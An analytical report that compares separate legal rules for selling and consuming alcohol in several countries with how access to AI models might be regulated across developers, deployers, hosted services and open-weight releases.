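# Separate rules for selling and for using a restricted product: what alcohol age limits suggest for access to AI models

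## The acts a law can restrict, and the path of an AI model to its user

Alcohol age limits are laws that set how old a person must be before anyone may sell them alcohol, or before they may drink it. Many countries set more than one. In Sweden, bars may serve people from 18, but shops may sell strong beer, wine and spirits only to people aged 20 or over. A 19-year-old may therefore order a strong beer in a bar but may not buy the same beer in a shop. The city guide Visit Stockholm lists these ages, along with an exception that lets 18-year-olds buy beer under 3.5% alcohol in grocery shops.

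Split rules set different conditions for different acts or places, such as selling and using, or bars and shops. The same person can face one rule for drinking a glass of beer at a bar and another for carrying off a bottle of the same beer from a shop, because both the act and the place differ.

Artificial intelligence raises a similar issue. One company trains a powerful model, another builds a product on it, and a third party, often a private person, types in the instructions. A government could set separate conditions for each of these acts. Whether it should depends partly on what separate rules for selling and using alcohol have achieved, and partly on how a model reaches its user.

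### Six acts

A law on a restricted product can restrict at least six acts: making it, selling it, supplying it without payment, buying it, possessing it and using it. Providers do the first three, and recipients do the last three. Banning one act does not ban the others, and real statutes leave gaps at every step.

Sweden's Alcohol Act has separate rules for making and selling alcohol. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i alkohollagen (2010:1622)* (2019), an amending act in the official statute book, partly rewrote it. The Act gives a state-owned company the sole right to sell strong beer, wine and spirits in shops, but forbids the company to manufacture them. Under the 2019 text, a farmer who made spirits from the farm's own crops could let visitors taste them on the spot but had no right to sell visitors a bottle to take home. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i alkohollagen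 (2010:1622)* (2025) has since added a chapter on farm sales.

Swedish rules on giving alcohol away are slightly looser than those on selling it. Nobody may give strong alcohol as a gift to a person under 20, but a host may offer a guest under that age a small amount if the guest drinks it there, the setting is orderly, and the offer is defensible given the guest's age and maturity. A parent who pours a 17-year-old half a glass of wine at dinner therefore probably does not break the law, although a shop that sold the same teenager a bottle would.

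A law can ban providing alcohol without making the recipient an offender. Colombian law, for example, forbids selling alcohol to anyone under 18 but does not forbid the young person to buy it. A law can also ban buying alcohol but allow possession. In Ontario, a 17-year-old may not buy a beer but may hold and drink one that a parent gives them at home.

A law can also restrict possession without restricting use. According to the *Highlight on Underage Drinking* (archived in 2020) from APIS, the US federal database of state alcohol policies, every state prohibits people under 21 from possessing alcohol, while most, but not all, prohibit them from buying or consuming it. Some states also prohibit "internal possession", which roughly means having alcohol in one's body. The use of a separate term suggests how literally the law distinguishes one act from another.

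The act a law restricts also determines who can break it. When a shop sells alcohol to a teenager, only the shop breaks a law that bans sales alone, while a law that bans possession alone is broken only by the teenager.

### From developer to end user

An AI model starts with a developer, the organisation that trains it. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, defines developers more broadly. It includes companies that train models from scratch and those that significantly extend a model's capabilities, for instance by training an existing model further or giving it new tools. Under this definition, a company can become a developer by modifying another company's model.

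The deployer is next in the path. It is an organisation that builds a product or service on a model and offers it to others. For example, a software firm that has trained no model of its own might sell law offices a tool for checking contracts. The firm's program sends each contract to the developer's model through an API (an interface by which one program sends requests to another) and shows the lawyer the response. The lawyer is the end user, the person who gives the model its instructions.

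Writers use different names for the parties in this chain. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists them as itself, the "operators" who build on its API, and the end users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence produced with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, instead uses the term "downstream AI developer", which also covers people who make new models out of old ones.

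One organisation can fill two of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and deployer, because it trains its models and offers them directly to the public in ChatGPT. A programmer who experiments alone with a developer's API has no deployer above them. The chain is therefore a list of roles, and a rule addressed to "deployers" will cover some developers but not every product.

### Two ways of reaching a model

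Under hosted access, the model stays on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls. The end user sends text to those computers and receives an answer. Chatbots on a phone work this way, and so does the contract-checking tool. Bengio and colleagues use "hosted access" more narrowly, for models that people can reach only through a particular application, and list API access as a separate level. This report groups the two because in both cases the user never holds a copy of the model. Even a service that lets customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) can keep the result on the host's machines.

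A host still has a good deal of power after release because it keeps the copy of the model. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a developer acting as host can watch how people use the model, limit how fast they use it, cut off an account, investigate abuse, improve the protections or withdraw the model.

A model has open weights if its developer has published the trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code. Publishing the weights lets a hospital run the model on its own premises without sending patient records to another company. It also lets researchers examine the model's internal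 workings, and lets speakers of a language that the large companies neglect adapt the model themselves.

Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Websites that distribute models can take a copy down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users. But this does little to stop a determined person if somebody else has already saved the file. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the result of opening a model as "permanent and widely distributed access".

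This contrast needs two qualifications. First, people who are allowed to download a model may not be able to run it. The largest open models need substantial computing power and technical skill, which is why Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Second, a cloud company can download open weights and sell access to them as an ordinary online service. Its customers then have hosted access to an open-weight model, but they depend on the cloud company, and the original developer may know nothing about them.

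Each of the six acts has a rough counterpart in AI when both routes are considered. Writers on alcohol policy and writers on AI rarely cite one another, so the correspondence is this report's reconstruction and doesn't come from either group.

| Act | Alcohol | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Brewing, distilling | Training by the developer | Training by the developer, then alteration by anyone |
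| Selling | Sale in a shop or bar | Subscriptions, fees per request | Often no sale; a cloud company may charge to run it |
| Supplying without payment | A host pouring a drink | A free version of a chatbot; a borrowed account | Publication of the weights; passing on a copy |
| Buying | Paying at the till | Opening a paid account | Usually a free download |
| Possessing | A bottle in the cupboard | No copy outside the host's machines | A file on the user's own computer |
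| Using | Drinking | Sending instructions to the host | Running the model on one's own hardware |

The two routes differ most in the row on possession. A person can use a hosted model for years without possessing it, much as someone can drink in bars and keep no alcohol at home.

### Safeguards and access tiers

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a model will do for a user. Developers build some of them into the weights by training the model to decline certain requests. Others are separate programs that run alongside the model. A filter can screen the user's request before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user, and a monitor can check many conversations for a pattern of abuse so that the company can close the account. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing both accidents and misuse, although filters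 take extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

When somebody downloads a model, the filters and monitors that run on the developer's machines are not included, and whoever runs the copy may or may not install new ones. Refusals trained into the model do come with the weights, but a person who has the weights can remove those refusals with further training. Tse and colleagues report that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens a model's protections.

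Because a host controls the safeguards, it can also set them differently for different customers. An access tier is a level of permitted capability, tied to conditions that the customer or user must meet. OpenAI, for example, offered its GPT-5.5 model in three tiers: standard safeguards by default, more finely adjusted safeguards for customers whose defensive security work it had verified, and a most permissive version for specialised work under stronger checks. OpenAI's rules for the middle tier required approved organisations to keep that access for internal security work and not use it to power products for their own customers.

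Toh and Jain argue that the debate over open and closed release confuses two decisions, how capable a system may become and who may obtain a given capability. Access tiers like these concern the second decision. Under Toh and Jain's proposal, simple models for teaching would be open to all, even anonymously. More capable models for research and business would require registration and identity checks as their power rises, and the most capable would go only to vetted organisations, through interfaces that record use. They want public bodies or a standards organisation to run the scheme, whereas developers today mostly set their own terms.

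### The question in three parts

The question of whether AI access should follow the pattern of alcohol law combines three questions, and a government could answer yes to one and no to the others.

One question is whether selling and using should carry different conditions. The developer and the deployer might have to test a model, check who their customers are and maintain safeguards, while the end user had lighter or different duties. Alcohol law can make a similar distinction between the purchase age, the youngest age at which a person may lawfully buy a product or be sold it, and the consumption age, the youngest age at which they may lawfully use it. Many countries set a purchase age but no general consumption age.

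A law can also restrict where a product is used. Alcohol law distinguishes on-premises sale, for drinking in the bar or restaurant, from off-premises sale, for drinking elsewhere. Sweden's lower age limit for strong beer, wine and spirits applies only on the premises, and the Alcohol Act forbids guests to carry away what the bar has served them. For AI, the computer that runs the model matters more than the room where the user sits. That computer can belong to a host, who can see the user's requests and stop answering them, or to the user.

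The remaining question is whether more capable models should carry stricter conditions, as spirits do in countries that let people buy beer at a younger age. Toh and Jain state the principle that access to AI should narrow as capability, autonomy and potential for harm grow. This is hard to apply in practice because models have no measure of strength comparable to the alcohol percentage on a beer label. Toh and Jain would judge each system on its capability, how independently it acts, the field in which people use it, its declared purpose and its safety record, and assign it the strictest tier that any of these indicates.

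## Why many countries restrict buying alcohol more than drinking it

The Licensing Act 2003, which covers England and Wales, sets a purchase age of 18. A shop assistant who sells alcohol to a 17-year-old commits an offence, and so does the 17-year-old. The buyer can be fined up to £1,000, while the seller's fine has no upper limit. The seller has a defence if they asked for proof of age and saw proof that would have convinced a reasonable person.

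The Act also restricts drinking, but only on licensed premises, where the minimum age is generally 18. However, a 16- or 17-year-old may drink beer, wine or cider with a table meal in a pub or restaurant if an adult buys the drink and an adult accompanies them at the meal. The purchase age is still 18, so a 17-year-old who buys the drink themselves commits an offence.

The law sets almost no rules for drinking at home. The Children and Young Persons Act 1933 forbids giving alcohol to a child under five, except on a doctor's orders, in sickness or in another urgent case. Only the adult who gives the alcohol commits an offence, so it is misleading to call five the British drinking age, as people sometimes do. Above that age, no statute sets a minimum age for drinking at home with family, though the general law on child cruelty and neglect still applies.

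### The American funding law

In the United States, the National Minimum Drinking Age Act of 1984 withholds a share of federal highway money from any state that allows "purchase or public possession" of alcohol by people under 21. The act is behind the country's drinking age of 21, but it does not mention drinking itself or the home. Congress tied the rule to funding because the Constitution leaves most alcohol regulation to the states. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987).

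Federal regulations further narrow "public possession" by excluding possession for an established religious purpose, for medical reasons, in private clubs, or in the company of a parent, guardian or spouse aged 21 or over. A state can therefore let people under 21 drink with a parent and still keep its highway money.

The minimum age for buying alcohol is nearly uniform across the United States, but many states let people below that age drink in certain places or with certain people. In Texas, a person under 21 may not buy alcohol but may drink it in the visible presence of an adult parent, guardian or spouse. Other states allow underage drinking only in certain places, usually a private home, and some also require a parent to be present. Wisconsin goes further and allows, but does not require, bars to serve underage customers who are with a parent.

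### Countries with no consumption age

New Zealand's Sale and Supply of Alcohol Act 2012 sets a "purchase age" of 18 but no general drinking age. For private drinking, it regulates the adult who supplies the alcohol. A parent or guardian may supply alcohol to their own child, and another adult may do so with the parent's express consent. Either must supply it responsibly, which a court judges by factors listed in the Act, including supervision, food, the strength of the drinks and how the young people will get home.

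French law also has no consumption age. It forbids selling alcohol to anyone under 18, requires the person serving to ask for proof of age, and forbids giving alcohol to minors in bars, shops and other public places. It does not cover private homes, and a minor who buys alcohol commits no offence by doing so.

| Place | Age to buy | Adult supply without payment | Drinking in private |
|---|---|---|---|
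| England and Wales | 18 | Allowed at home, except to a child under five | No minimum age |
| Texas | 21 | Parent, guardian or adult spouse only, who must stay present | Allowed in that person's presence |
| New Zealand | 18 | Parent or guardian, or another adult with their consent | No minimum age |
| France | 18 | Forbidden in bars, shops and public places | No minimum age |

The column on adult supply varies most. Social supply means passing alcohol to someone who is not allowed to buy it, and the supplier is usually a friend or relative who takes no payment. A purchase age does not directly restrict this, because the older friend who buys the beer is a lawful customer and the shop cannot easily know who will drink it.

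Legislators have tried several ways to stop adults from helping minors obtain or drink alcohol. English law makes it an offence to buy alcohol on behalf of someone under 18, which covers a stranger whom teenagers ask to buy it for them. New Zealand's consent rule targets the host of a teenage party who decides whether other people's children may drink. Some American states and towns hold hosts liable for allowing underage drinking on their property, even if the guests brought the alcohol. All of these laws are harder to enforce than a sales ban, because the only witnesses are often the people who drank the alcohol.

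### Reasons for putting the burden on the seller

The practical reason is that sellers are far fewer than drinkers and easier to find. A licensed shop has an address, opening hours and an owner the authorities have approved. Inspectors can test it by sending in a teenager to try to buy alcohol, and English law exempts the teenager from the purchase offence when a police or trading standards officer has asked for the attempt. A shop that fails can lose its licence, which usually costs it far more than a fine.

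Privacy is another reason. To enforce a consumption age at home, the police would need to find out what families drink at dinner, which could mean searching houses, questioning children about their parents or relying on informers. A government might think 15-year-olds should not drink wine and still decide that a ban on drinking at home is not worth the intrusion.

Parents also know things that lawmakers cannot, such as whether a child is 11 or nearly 18, whether the occasion is a religious ceremony or a party, and whether the child tends to stop after half a glass. Sweden's exception for hosts leaves part of this judgement to the adult who is present. But some parents judge badly, and their children may be the ones who most need protection.

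Finally, legislators hesitate to punish the people whom the law is meant to protect. A fine or a court record can harm a 16-year-old for longer than drinking a beer would. Fear of punishment can also make drinking more dangerous, since teenagers may hesitate to call an ambulance for a friend who has passed out. For this reason, many American states have passed medical amnesty laws, which shield underage drinkers from some penalties when they seek emergency help.

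Rules that focus on the seller can still penalise the young buyer. If a refused customer risks nothing, they can try every shop in town until one sells. England's compromise is to fine the buyer less than the seller, which addresses that problem and still puts most of the burden on the shop. France and Colombia have chosen otherwise.

### Kraakman's conditions for a useful gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a party the law makes responsible for stopping another person's wrongdoing by refusing to serve them. *Gatekeepers* (1986), by the American corporate law scholar Reinier Kraakman, sets out four conditions under which it makes sense to hold gatekeepers liable. Its main examples are professionals such as lawyers and accountants, who can withhold the approval that a fraudulent transaction needs. The conditions also fit a shop selling alcohol, though unevenly.

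Kraakman's first condition is serious misconduct that practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter. If ordinary fines stopped teenagers from buying alcohol, there would be little reason to involve the shop. But teenagers have little money to pay fines, the police catch few of them, and a penalty harsh enough to make up for the low risk of being caught would strike most people as cruel. Alcohol probably meets this condition, at least for younger buyers.

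His second condition is that the gatekeeper lacks adequate reasons of its own to prevent the misconduct. A shop earns money from each sale, and most of the harm from a drunk 15-year-old falls on other people. Some owners will refuse to sell to minors out of conscience or to protect their local reputation, but a competitor without those scruples takes their customers, so the law has to give shops a reason to refuse.

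The third condition, which is harder to meet, is that gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers. If ten shops refuse a minor, one lax shop can still make the sale. Licensing helps because it puts every lawful seller under the same duty, but it doesn't stop minors from getting alcohol from an older cousin or a cupboard at home. Alcohol law therefore meets this condition only in part, and it falls furthest short where social supply is easiest. Rules on AI companies can also be tested against this condition, because customers refused by one company may be able to go elsewhere.

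Kraakman's last condition is that legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Checking an identity card takes seconds. Working out whether a 30-year-old is buying cider for the teenagers outside takes much longer, and a shop would have to question its customers to do it thoroughly. This may be why sellers are legally expected to check the buyer's age but to find out much less about who will drink the alcohol.

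Kraakman also distinguished between gatekeepers who act like bouncers, deciding at the door whether to admit someone, and those who act like chaperones, who stay in a continuing relationship and can notice misconduct as it develops. An off-licence acts like a bouncer, since its influence mostly ends when the customer leaves. Bar staff can do some chaperoning, and a parent at the table can do more.

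### Do seller rules work as intended?

The case for placing the burden on sellers depends on whether they respond to enforcement. Complying with the Minimum Drinking Age, an American trial that Alexander Wagenaar, Traci Toomey and Darin Erickson reported in 2005, measured how police checks affected alcohol sales. The researchers sent young-looking buyers without identification to shops and bars over a long period. A check initially cut the likelihood of a sale at the checked business by about 17%. In shops the effect disappeared within three months, while in bars roughly half of it remained. This suggests that sellers do respond to enforcement, but a government that checks them only once should expect to lose much of the benefit.

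Compliance matters only if it changes what young people drink. A study from Austria complicates the argument. *Minimum Legal Drinking Age and the Social Gradient in Binge Drinking* (2022), by Alexander Ahammer, Stefan Bauernschuster, Martin Halla and Hannah Lachenmaier, examines the country's age limit of 16 using a regression discontinuity, which compares people just below and just above a cut-off to isolate the effect of crossing it. Teenagers a few weeks either side of their sixteenth birthday are alike in most respects, so a sudden jump in drinking at that birthday is good evidence that the legal limit affects drinking.

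The researchers found that teenagers drank more often and more heavily as soon as they reached 16, and that hospital admissions for alcohol intoxication rose too. The effects were stronger for boys and for teenagers from poorer backgrounds.

Ahammer and his co-authors found that the effect did not appear to come from 16-year-olds being able to buy alcohol when 15-year-olds could not. Their field study of sales to minors supported this, because young people below the limit could already get alcohol from sellers. Perhaps teenagers and their parents treat the legal age as a sign of when drinking becomes acceptable, and relax once the teenager reaches it.

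This finding supports having an age limit, since drinking rose when the limit ceased to apply. It also weakens the usual explanation for why a purchase age works, which is that sellers keep alcohol away from young people. If the legal age reduces drinking in large part by shaping what people think is proper, a consumption age might do so too, even if the police never enforced it at home.

The Austrian result supports that argument only to a point. It comes from a country where sellers often failed to refuse sales, so it is weaker evidence of what strict enforcement would achieve. Tobacco is the best place to look for a direct comparison of seller penalties with user penalties.

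### Tobacco and the penalties on young smokers

From the 1990s, many American states and towns passed laws penalising minors for buying, using or possessing tobacco. Penalties include fines, community service, smoking-education classes and, in some places, the loss of a driving licence. Supporters argued that it was unfair to punish a shop assistant while the teenager who lied about their age went unpunished.

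Melanie Wakefield and Gary Giovino reviewed the evidence in *Teen Penalties for Tobacco Possession, Use, and Purchase* (2003) and concluded that such penalties were unlikely to reduce youth smoking much across the population. Few young smokers expect to be caught, and rare, delayed penalties deter poorly. Wakefield and Giovino also worried that the laws could undermine discipline by parents and schools, draw attention away from more effective measures, and let tobacco companies shift responsibility for their marketing onto children.

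A later experiment found more favorable results for penalizing minors. In *A Randomized Trial Evaluating Tobacco Possession-Use-Purchase Laws in the USA* (2008), Leonard Jason and colleagues randomly assigned 24 Illinois towns either to work to reduce tobacco sales to minors or to do that and also fine minors for possessing or using tobacco. Smoking among young people rose more slowly in the towns that did both. The trial is stronger evidence than a review of mostly observational work, but it tested fines only as an addition to seller enforcement, so it cannot show that fines would work in place of it.

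Enforcing tobacco age limits against retailers has a better record of reducing illegal sales than of reducing smoking. The Synar Amendment, a 1992 federal law, ties some health funding to state enforcement of tobacco sales ages, much as the highway law does for alcohol. The share of inspected shops that sold to minors fell from about 40% in 1997 to about 10% by the 2010s. But Lindsay Stead and Tim Lancaster's Cochrane review, *Interventions for Preventing Tobacco Sales to Minors* (2005), found limited evidence that better compliance had reduced young people's smoking or made tobacco seem harder to get. Teenagers could still get tobacco from friends or from shops that kept selling to them.

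Joseph DiFranza interpreted the evidence more favourably in *Which Interventions Against the Sale of Tobacco to Minors Can Be Expected to Reduce Smoking?* (2012). He separated programmes that disrupted sales from those that only warned or trained shopkeepers, and found that smoking fell where sales were disrupted. This is roughly what Kraakman's third condition would predict. If only some shops comply, a determined buyer can go to another, so the benefit appears only once most of the alternatives are gone.

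On balance, the tobacco evidence favours starting with the seller, but less strongly than public health writers sometimes suggest. When Congress raised the national tobacco sales age to 21 in 2019, it put the federal duty on retailers and created no federal penalty for young buyers, though some states still penalise young people.

### Accompanied drinking in Germany

Germany is the most direct test of the argument about parents, because its law lifts a restriction on sellers when a parent is present. The Youth Protection Act forbids pubs, shops and others in public places to give beer, wine or sparkling wine to anyone under 16, or to let them drink it there, and sets a higher age for spirits. Section 9(2) makes an exception to the beer and wine rule for 14- and 15-year-olds who are with a parent or another person with legal custody, so being with an older brother or a friend's father is not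 enough.

Germany's exception for accompanied teenagers lets them buy the drink as well as consume it, as the federal government confirmed in a reply to the states (Bundesregierung, 2026). A 14-year-old at a restaurant with her mother may therefore order her own beer. In England, the young drinker must be at least 16, and the adult at the table meal must buy the drink.

In Kraakman's terms, Germany replaces a bouncer, the waiter, with a chaperone, the girl's mother. The waiter has only just met the girl, so he defers to her mother. If the mother leaves, the waiter is again responsible for enforcing the age limit. That duty has some force, since violations can bring fines of up to €50,000, according to VIBSS, an information service for sports clubs. VIBSS also warns clubs that they are responsible for compliance at their own events.

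Parliament wrote the exception into the original Act of 1952. It relied on Article 6(2) of the constitution, which protects the right of parents to raise their children, and it expected parents to act responsibly. The exception also suited custom, since families had for generations celebrated a confirmation, or the secular coming-of-age ceremony called the Jugendweihe, with beer or sparkling wine (*Kabinett*, Ludwigsburger Kreiszeitung, 2026).

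In September 2025 the Bundesrat (2025), the chamber that represents the state governments, asked the federal government to draft a repeal of the rule. It argued that the brain is especially vulnerable to alcohol during puberty and that people who start early are more likely to drink riskily or become dependent later. It cited a 2021 survey in which 63.3% of 14- and 15-year-olds had tried alcohol, compared with 19.8% of 12- and 13-year-olds. About one in twelve of the older group had drunk heavily at least once in the previous month, and about one in seventeen drank regularly.

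These figures show that drinking is common at 14 and 15, but not how much of it happens beside a parent in a restaurant. The exception in section 9(2) covers only that kind of drinking, so it does not apply to a teenager who gets drunk with friends in a park.

The Bundesrat claims that accompanied drinking clearly worsens how young people handle alcohol, compared with a consistent ban. Its resolution cites no study, but some research points in that direction. Richard Mattick and colleagues (2018, *The Lancet Public Health*) followed about 1,900 Australian teenagers for six years. The odds of later binge drinking were about two and a half times as high for those who got alcohol only from their parents as for those who got it from nobody. Barbara McMorris and colleagues (2011) compared pupils in Washington State with pupils in Victoria, Australia, where adults were more tolerant of supervised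 drinking. They found that supervised drinking was associated with more alcohol-related harm in both places.

Neither team could assign families to supply alcohol or withhold it. Parents who pour wine for a 14-year-old may differ from other parents in ways that also affect later drinking, and some may do so because their child has already started. The researchers adjusted for many such differences but cannot have accounted for all of them. "Clearly negative" is therefore stronger than the evidence allows. The studies do undermine the hope that a supervised start teaches moderation, since the researchers looked for that benefit and did not find it.

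Other supporters of repeal made simpler arguments. The Bundesarbeitsgemeinschaft Kinder- und Jugendschutz, a federation of child-protection bodies, objected that the parental privilege gives young people legal access to alcohol at a sensitive age. Karl Lauterbach, as health minister, argued in *Lauterbach für Verbot von „begleitetem Trinken“ für Jugendliche* that alcohol is no less harmful to children when adults are present. That is true of any given amount of alcohol, but it does not quite answer the case for the exception, which was that a parent might influence how much the child drinks.

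The strongest defence is probably still the one from 1952. If parents may decide whether a 15-year-old has a glass of wine at home, it is odd to deny them the same decision at the restaurant next door, where staff and other guests can see what happens. A ban might also move some of the drinking back home. Few organised groups have made this case in public. The nearest example is *Kinder und Jugendliche wirksam vor Gefahren schützen* (2025), an entry in the parliamentary lobby register by the winegrowers' federation, the Deutscher Weinbauverband. It defends the Youth Protection Act's general approach, calling the Act proven and adding that it should also help young people become self-determined adults. The federation first registered the entry well before the government's bill.

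Most of the rest of the drinks trade no longer opposes deleting the exception. The Bundesverband Wein, Sekt und Spirituosen's *Unterstützung von Maßnahmen, die zu einem zeitgemäßen Jugendschutz beitragen* (2026) supports the deletion. *Änderung des Jugendschutzgesetzes* (2026), from the independent brewers' association Private Brauereien Deutschland, agrees to it but asks that the ordinary age limits stay as they are. The brewers may see little loss in giving up the exception if that protects sales to 16- and 17-year-olds, which matter more to them.

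On 12 August 2026 the German cabinet approved a bill to end accompanied drinking in public, according to n-tv's *Bundesregierung will begleitetes Trinken verbieten* (2026). The change is one short article in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Strukturreform der Kinder- und Jugendhilfe*, a long bill mostly about child welfare services, school assistants and foster care. In the explanatory text, the government acknowledges the constitutional reasoning of 1952 but sets it aside, arguing that research has since shown that the exception encourages an early start to drinking.

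The bill would delete section 9(2) without replacing it. A pub would have to refuse to serve alcohol to a 15-year-old even with a parent present, but the bill would not create a minimum drinking age at home, so the parent could still let the child drink there. This fits poorly with the research, because studies of parental supply mostly concern alcohol that parents provide in private. In line with the general pattern of alcohol law, the government is restricting the part of accompanied drinking that it can reach through sellers and leaving the larger part to parents.

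The bill was still before parliament in October 2026. The Bundestag's *Strukturreform bei Kinder- und Jugendhilfe* (2026) announced it on 1 October as number 21/8274. A press release in Politikexpress, *Kinder- und Jugendhilfe modernisieren, ohne Kinder zurückzulassen* (2026), listed the first reading for 8 October, and the Bundestag's *Öffentliche Anhörung zur Strukturreform der Kinder- und Jugendhilfe* (2026) scheduled a committee hearing for 12 October. The Bundesrat must also approve the bill. It asked for the repeal but has to consider the welfare provisions too. The alcohol rule would change the day after the law is officially published.

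## Different ages for bars and for shops

Germany's exception for accompanied teenagers relies on a parent to supervise a young drinker in a pub, while Sweden relies on the pub's staff. Systembolaget, the state-owned chain of alcohol shops, must refuse anyone under 20, so Swedes aged 18 and 19 can buy strong drink only in places such as pubs, where staff supervise the drinking.

In 1917 Sweden banned bar sales to people under 18 and shop sales to people under 21, and in 1969 it lowered the shop age to 20. *Too Young to Die* (2018), by the Lund University health economists Heckley, Gerdtham and Jarl, was the first study to measure the effects of this arrangement.

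### Why a bar might be safer than a shop

A Swedish bar must not sell alcohol to anyone who is noticeably drunk. Systembolaget also has duties, such as keeping short opening hours and encouraging moderation, but its staff cannot see how fast a customer drinks at home. Only the bar can therefore be a chaperone in Kraakman's sense.

A drink in a bar costs far more than the same drink from Systembolaget, and most 18-year-olds have little money, so restricting them to bars also works rather like a tax on their drinking.

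Swedish legislators set the age for shops two years higher than the age for bars to stop older friends from buying alcohol for minors. An 18-year-old often still goes to school with 16-year-olds, but a 20-year-old usually does not. An 18-year-old also can't easily supply minors from a bar, because guests are not allowed to take their drinks away.

Supervision and price are supposed to change how 18- and 19-year-olds drink, and the gap between the two ages is meant to protect younger people. The Lund study did not test whether the gap protects them, because it compared people before and after their own birthdays. That comparison would not capture any effect on a 16-year-old whose friends can no longer buy vodka.

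### What changes at each birthday

Heckley and colleagues used a regression discontinuity at ages 18 and 20. Their drinking data came from a telephone survey that reached about 1,500 people a month from 2001 to 2011 and asked about the previous 30 days. Around 9,000 respondents were within two years of each birthday. Their health data came from national registers of every death and hospital stay from 1969 to 2015, with outpatient and emergency visits from 2001.

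The basic equation is short:

y = α + β × D + f(age) + ε

Here y is an outcome, such as whether a person drank in the past month. D is 0 before the birthday and 1 after it, f(age) is the gradual change with age, α is a starting level, and ε is everything else that differs between people. The researchers wanted to estimate β, the size of any sudden jump at the birthday. They fitted a separate straight line on each side, using only people within a certain distance of the birthday, then repeated this with half and twice that distance. If a jump appears in only one of the three versions, it may just result from fitting straight lines to a curve.

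The table gives the main estimates from Heckley and colleagues. "External causes" are injuries, poisonings and violence, as opposed to ordinary illness.

| Outcome | At 18 | At 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Drank alcohol in the past month | Up 6 percentage points | No clear change |
| Days of heavy drinking, among people with any | Up 16% | No clear change |
| Drank home-brewed or smuggled alcohol | No clear change | Down 5 percentage points |
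| Hospital visits for external causes | Up 7% | Up 9% |
| Deaths from all causes | Up 12% | No clear change |
| Road deaths | Up 24% | No clear change |
| Suicides | No clear change | Down 22% |

Two of these figures are easy to misread. The abstract gives the rise in drinkers at 18 as 6%, but it is 6 percentage points. About two-thirds of people aged 16 to 19 had drunk in the past month, so the relative increase is nearer 10%. The abstract also gives a 16% increase in drinking days, which fits days of heavy drinking, meaning at least a bottle of wine, four cans of strong beer or a similar amount. These rose by about 0.6 a month from an average of 3.6. The main estimate for drinking days of every kind was an extra day a month on an average of nine or ten, and it was too imprecise to rule out no change.

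Young people who had just turned 18 drank more often but did not drink more on each occasion, and when they drank beer or spirits, they had slightly less. The increase was larger among men. Bars are a more likely cause than ordinary shops, which can also start selling weak beer to people when they turn 18, because the increase appeared in strong beer, cider and spirits but not clearly in weak beer.

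The jump in drinking at 18 in the survey could reflect more honest answers, since 17-year-olds may hide their drinking and 18-year-olds may admit to it. Hospital records make this less plausible as a full explanation. Visits that doctors linked to alcohol rose by about 26% at 18, and visits after assaults by about 25%, even excluding the effect of the birthday itself and the day after. Without that correction, alcohol-related visits rose by 45%, so birthday parties account for a good deal of the increase.

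The increase in assaults weakens the case that bars keep young drinkers safe. A licensee can refuse a drunk customer another beer, but has much less control over what happens outside at closing time.

The study found no clear jump in how many young people drank, or how much, when they turned 20 and could first buy from Systembolaget. They did turn away from home-brewed and smuggled alcohol, which about one in six people of that age had drunk in the past month. The higher shop age therefore seems to have pushed some 18- and 19-year-olds towards illegal supplies, and a government should weigh that harm against any benefit.

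The missing jump could mean that the shop age limit does very little, because 19-year-olds already get the alcohol they want, or that it works gradually. Heckley and colleagues favour the second reading, because 19-year-olds can ask 20-year-old friends to go to the shop, and they have more such friends as they get closer to 20. Access then grows month by month, and a method designed to detect sudden jumps will miss it. We can't infer from either reading how much 18-year-olds would drink if Systembolaget served them.

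Hospital visits at 20 are harder to explain. Visits for external causes rose although drinking apparently did not, and visits for self-harm rose by about 22% while suicides fell. The paper says that these results are unexplained. The study tested dozens of outcomes, so one or two odd results could be due to chance.

### Deaths at 18

Heckley and colleagues' results tables show an increase in mortality at 18, although their abstract reports no discernible increase at 18 or 20. The abstract is right about 20. At 18, deaths from all causes rose by about 12% in the main estimate and by 11% when the researchers used a wider range of ages. With the narrowest range, the estimate fell to 5% and was not distinguishable from zero, so part of the rise may be a steepening trend rather than a jump.

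The rise came from deaths in motor accidents, which went up by about 24%, though the narrowest comparison again gives a smaller and uncertain figure. Deaths from other external causes fell slightly, if they changed at all. Swedes can also get a driving licence at 18, so a regression discontinuity cannot separate the effect of being allowed into bars from the effect of being allowed to drive.

The study attributes the rise in road deaths at 18 to the driving licence. Its evidence is that deaths from alcohol-related causes fell at that age, when they should have risen if drinking were killing people. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the study counts each death under only one heading and puts road accidents before alcohol, so a drunk driver's death counts as a road death. The fall also amounts to only about ten deaths over more than four decades. Better evidence for the licence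 explanation is that hospital visits after road accidents did not jump at 18. It is probably fairest to say that road deaths rise at 18 in Sweden, but that nobody knows how many of them involve the new right to drink in bars.

### The comparison with the United States

Heckley and colleagues suggest that a two-part limit may help young people through the change to unrestricted drinking. They base this largely on a comparison with America, where the purchase age is 21 in both bars and shops. Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin, in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (2009), found that Americans drank on 21% more days after turning 21 and that their death rate rose by 9%. The extra deaths included suicides, road deaths and deaths directly due to alcohol. In Sweden the jump in drinking looked smaller, and only road deaths rose.

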